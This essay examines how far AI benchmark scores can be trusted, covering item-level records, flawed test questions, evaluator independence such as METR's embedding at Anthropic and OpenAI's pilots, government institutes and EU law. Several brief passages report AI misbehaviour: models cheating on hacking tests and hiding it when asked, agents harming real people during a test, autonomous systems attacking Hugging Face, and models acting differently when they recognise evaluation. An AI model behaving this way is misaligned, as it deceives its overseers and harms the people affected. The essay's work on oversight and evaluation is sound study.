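Most leaderboards publish one number per model. An item-level record lists every question and shows how each model did on it. Outsiders can use this record to compare two models question by question, recalculate the margins of error and look for questions with unusual results.

Suppose 40 models take a test. On one question, the 20 best models overall are right 30% of the time and the 20 worst are right 70% of the time. Better models shouldn't do worse, so the official answer may be wrong or the wording ambiguous. Stanford AI Lab's *Fantastic Bugs* describes a method that uses patterns like this to choose questions for experts to review, with a language model making a first check. Across nine widely used benchmarks, up to 84% of the questions it ranked most suspicious were flawed. Fixing faulty questions can also change how models rank, as it did for one model described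 in Stanford HAI's *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025).

The 84% figure doesn't show how many flawed questions the method missed. The method needs models to differ on a question, so it can't find a flaw in a question that every model gets wrong. This is a serious limitation for very hard tests such as the early FrontierMath, where models would have failed both impossible problems and difficult ones.

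Full records also include what the model wrote. For most of the tests it runs itself, Epoch AI lets readers see every exchange with the model and how the software scored each answer. These records can explain puzzling results. For example, some older models scored about 15% on GPQA Diamond, where guessing would give 25%. The models had put answers in the wrong format, and the scoring program gave those answers no credit.

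Publishing the questions in these records could contaminate future models, so Epoch AI makes visitors pass a check that blocks automated programs, including those that collect training text from the web. A person could still copy the questions by hand. For FrontierMath, Epoch AI publishes the records only for public problems, and a copyright dispute has kept it from publishing the records for another mathematics test.

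A tester who can't publish the questions can still number them and publish which ones each model got right. Without reading the questions, outsiders could then redo the statistics and tell the tester which ones look suspicious. The EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers who study AI evaluation, has proposed a shared format for evaluation results, which would make records from different testers easier to combine.

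### Reporting how a test was run

Records of a model's answers are hard to interpret without details of the test setup. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 65% on GPQA Diamond. Epoch AI ran the test 16 times and got an average of 55%, with a margin of 3 points. That ten-point gap is larger than many improvements companies announce. Epoch AI attributes such discrepancies to differences in settings, but it often can't identify the exact cause because testers don't report their prompts or how randomly the model chose its words.

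Checklists are meant to prevent such omissions. *BetterBench* (2024) used expert interviews and earlier research to develop 46 criteria covering a benchmark from its design to its maintenance. It then applied them to 24 benchmarks. Anka Reuel, one of its creators, says in a talk that many benchmarks had too little documentation for others to reproduce the results, and that almost all failed to distinguish real differences from noise. Reuel says in *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?* that many benchmark creators have since adopted the checklist.

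The study by Bean and colleagues also led to a checklist that focuses on whether a benchmark measures what its creators say it measures. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published guidance on running and reporting automated benchmark tests. The guidance is voluntary, so a company can follow it for only some of its models.

A checklist takes much less work than an audit, but it mostly shows whether information exists. A creator can still report a margin of error that is too small, or describe in detail a poor way of choosing questions. Good documentation also doesn't stop others from claiming too much. Reuel notes, for example, that some developers present GPQA as a test of graduate-level reasoning in general.

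## Who runs the evaluations: independence, access and funding

Few people who read a benchmark score will rerun the test, so they have to decide how far to trust whoever ran it. The evaluator's credibility is different from the test's validity, since an independent organisation can run a bad test and a company can run a good one on its own model. Epoch AI sells no AI models, yet its FrontierMath benchmark contained many errors. Outsiders can check OpenAI's criticisms of SWE-bench Verified for themselves, whatever interest it has in the result.

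An evaluator's independence matters most when nobody else can repeat the evaluation. If both the questions and the model are public, other testers can expose a false score. If either is secret, readers have to trust the evaluator, so it helps to know who paid, who chose the tests and who could change the report.

### Five kinds of evaluator

| Evaluator | Who usually pays | Who chooses the tests | Access to models | Who can block or edit results | Can others repeat the work? |
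|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | The company itself | The company | Full, including unreleased models | The company | Only with released models and public tests |
| Nonprofits, such as METR and Epoch AI | Donors, sometimes developers | The nonprofit, sometimes within limits a developer sets | Released models, and others by agreement | Developers, for non-public information | Often, unless the questions or models are private |
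| Companies that sell evaluations, such as Mercor | Clients, who may include developers | The company | Mostly released models | The company, and sometimes the client | Partly, since many of the tests are private |
| Universities | Research grants, sometimes developers | The researchers | Mostly released models | Rarely anyone outside the university | Usually, if the researchers publish their data and code |
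| Government institutes | Taxpayers | The institute, within government priorities | Early access, mostly by voluntary agreement | The government, and developers for confidential information | Rarely, for tests of dangerous skills |

Each of these typical arrangements has its own weakness. Developers know the most about their models but have the most to gain from high scores. Academic researchers can publish what they like, but they rarely have the access or computing power to study the best models closely. For example, the experiment on test preparation by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues included no models larger than 70 billion parameters.

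Refusing payment doesn't make an evaluator fully independent. A nonprofit that wants to test an unreleased model still needs the developer's permission, and could lose it by publishing something the developer dislikes.

### The FrontierMath affair

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25% of FrontierMath, on which no earlier model had passed 2%. Epoch AI did not acknowledge OpenAI's support in the paper introducing the benchmark until then. OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath and could see most of the problems and their solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems said nobody had told them this.

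Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, admitted in January 2025 that the organisation should have been more open about its partnership with OpenAI. Its contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around the time of o3's launch, and Besiroglu said it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. OpenAI had made only a verbal agreement not to train its models on the problems.

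Epoch AI then explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. Epoch AI promised to be more open with contributors about funding and access, and arranged to withhold from OpenAI the solutions to about 50 problems. When it added the harder Tier 4 later in 2025, again with OpenAI's money, it disclosed the funding and withheld about 20 problems entirely.

Epoch AI can now compare a model's scores on the 50 held-back problems and the 250 shared ones. But for a model that solves about half the problems, the gap would have to be about 15 percentage points or more to be clearly distinguishable from chance.

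Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained on the problems. The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored only about 10% when Epoch AI tested it, but this wasn't the same version as in December, and Epoch AI used a different setup and selection of problems. It would also be hard to argue now that leaked answers explain OpenAI's progress in mathematics, because its models have since proved conjectures whose answers weren't known.

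The secrecy about FrontierMath's funding did more damage than the funding itself. Readers can allow for a conflict of interest if they know about it, but for the first weeks after the benchmark's release they had no reason to ask whether a developer had seen the problems.

Google DeepMind, another developer, paid for the paper behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, and researchers from its AGI Safety & Alignment team helped write it. Epoch AI discloses this in its description of the index and says the index is an independent product to which it has full rights. It has also published the code, so a sceptic can recalculate the scores with different choices. The record score of 174 belongs to a model from Anthropic, a competitor of Google, so it doesn't obviously favour the funder, although Google also owns a stake in Anthropic.

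### METR's work inside Anthropic

Outside teams have tested early versions of OpenAI's models since GPT-4, according to OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing*. Until recently, such tests often took place shortly before a model's release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model can do harm while its developer is using it only internally. A test of the finished model also reveals little about the company's own safeguards, and the model may behave differently if it recognises the test.

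In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to give outside evaluators "employee-like" access. OpenAI's autonomous systems had already attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, alarming many people in the field.

METR is the first outside evaluator to place staff at Anthropic. Six of its employees now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools, as EconoTimes reports in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their reports, as Boero stresses in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the developer they examine or depend on it financially or operationally.

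METR had already been studying how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

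METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's version of the ECI, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other versions of the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

When METR included models from all developers, the figure was only 1.4. The difference may arise because the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Either way, a doubling at one company doesn't establish that AI as a whole is improving twice as fast.

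METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides unusually direct evidence about the pace of progress inside a leading company, but outsiders can't check most of it. Anthropic could redact any information that wasn't already public, and the evaluators state that the company removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. They were free to disclose that these redactions had been made, and they list the kinds of evidence they could and couldn't discuss.

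A British House of Commons committee wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that Anthropic would not hand over the unredacted report, because the missing information is commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR’s work".

METR's access did reveal uncertainty that Anthropic's public statements had left out. In August, Anthropic publicly reported that AI sped up its researchers by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR also read a confidential version of the report, in which Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

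METR has also disagreed publicly with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts the company's view that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, Anthropic can revoke any authority it has, and it has too many personal ties to the company. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to withdraw. METR itself has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

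METR's disagreement with Anthropic is evidence that these ties don't prevent it from criticising the company. The objection about authority is harder to answer. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Those supervisors have legal authority, but METR can stay only as long as Anthropic lets it.

### OpenAI's pilots

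On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including cases the company's own tests missed. Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

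Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months to find out whether models covertly work against their developers, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but can't request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

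*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published by the nonprofit research lab Transluce, gives unusually detailed terms. Starting in early December, Transluce's staff will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception. They can use a handful of models and read the models' unedited reasoning. OpenAI approves the staff and covers the computing costs, but doesn't pay Transluce. OpenAI also decides on requests for more access, and Transluce will publicly report which requests OpenAI turned down. OpenAI can request redactions to the report, and Transluce can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive an unredacted version.

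OpenAI can also ask evaluators to delay publication. The principles it set out in September include time to fix problems before a report appears (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A short delay is reasonable when a report describes a security hole that others could exploit, but if the delay is long, OpenAI could replace the model before the public sees the report.

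Transluce says its access is not "employee-like". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz welcomes the voluntary pilots but considers OpenAI's pledge unmet, which is a fair judgement on the terms published so far.

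The pilots will add little direct evidence about general progress, because they examine how models behave and how well OpenAI monitors them. But they could affect how people interpret capability scores. For instance, if Transluce found that OpenAI's tests often miss cheating, readers would have reason to doubt other results that depend on the same monitoring.

These arrangements also give evaluators the right to disclose the restrictions, which Epoch AI lacked in 2024. A reader who knows that Transluce can't publish results on internal models won't mistake its silence about them for reassurance. Disclosure doesn't make the work repeatable, though. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

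### Government institutes

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the government's technology department, tests models for dangerous abilities such as hacking and studies how they persuade people. It publishes many of its findings, including some that are unwelcome to the companies whose cooperation it needs. For example, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the models AISI caught cheating on hacking tests did not disclose it when asked.

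AISI's results can also be compared with those of other evaluators. AISI found that two recent open-weight models were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's cybersecurity index shows a gap of six to seven months. Similar results from two organisations with different funders are better evidence than either result alone, although the organisations may have used some of the same tests.

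Government institutes can also have accidents when they run evaluations. In August, the AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that AI agents with internet access had acted against real people during a hacking test. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its riskiest evaluations, tightened its controls and resumed most testing around the start of October.

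AISI has no guaranteed access to new American models. In September the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share models with AISI until US officials had tested them (Ross Kelly, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, 2026). The models included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, which went on sale that week. By October 11 the US government had dropped the request, according to a Telegraph report cited in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). For a few weeks, a foreign government influenced which models AISI could examine before release.

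The US counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a division of the Commerce Department. In August the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing how well models can hack (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). A month later it still hadn't published the framework (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Outsiders can't judge whether a test is valid without knowing what it contains.

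PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) adds that officials asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about CAISSI's independence. A publicly funded institute doesn't rely on AI companies for money, but its government may have an interest in the national industry's success.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act relies less on companies' goodwill. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those that pose a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers must evaluate these models with up-to-date methods, including attempts to make them misbehave, and report serious incidents.

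The Act lets developers do this testing themselves. A voluntary code of practice from 2025 asks for independent outside evaluators, except when a model is similar to one already known to be safe enough or the developer can't find qualified evaluators. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused.

The Act gives the European Commission enforcement powers from August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An evaluator with this kind of legal backing wouldn't need a developer's invitation, an independence that Gyges found METR lacked.

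None of these rules requires a developer to publish benchmark scores. They are meant to prevent serious harm, and the detailed reports go to the Commission's AI Office. The EU could therefore have good evidence about the most capable models while the public sees only summaries.

### Models the public can't test

Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis mostly score models that people can already use, but developers have stronger ones. On Anthropic's version of the ECI, one of its unreleased models is 6.9 points ahead of Fable 5.2. If a point means about the same on Epoch's version, the lead is roughly six months of progress at the public trend of 14 points a year. If Anthropic is now improving twice as fast, as METR estimates, the lead is closer to three months.

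A constant delay between building and releasing models would make public scores too low at any given time without changing how fast they rise, but a changing delay would also distort the rate. The table shows what the public would see over one year if the best models improved by 14 points a year.

| Delay at the start of the year | Delay at the end | Months of progress the public sees | Rise in the public score |
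|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | 12 | 14 points |
| 3 months | 6 months | 9 | 10.5 points |
| 6 months | 3 months | 15 | 17.5 points |

Progress can seem to slow down when companies become more cautious about releasing models, and to speed up when they hurry. A record above the trend, like Fable 5.2's, could partly reflect a shorter delay before release.

However good their tests are, outside evaluators can examine an unreleased model only if its developer gives them access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR examine their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. But METR needed the companies' approval to release any non-public information.

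Developers could help, without revealing how their models work, by publishing the date they finished training each one. Researchers could then plot scores against that date instead of the release date. This would remove much of the distortion for released models, but it would still leave out models that companies never release.
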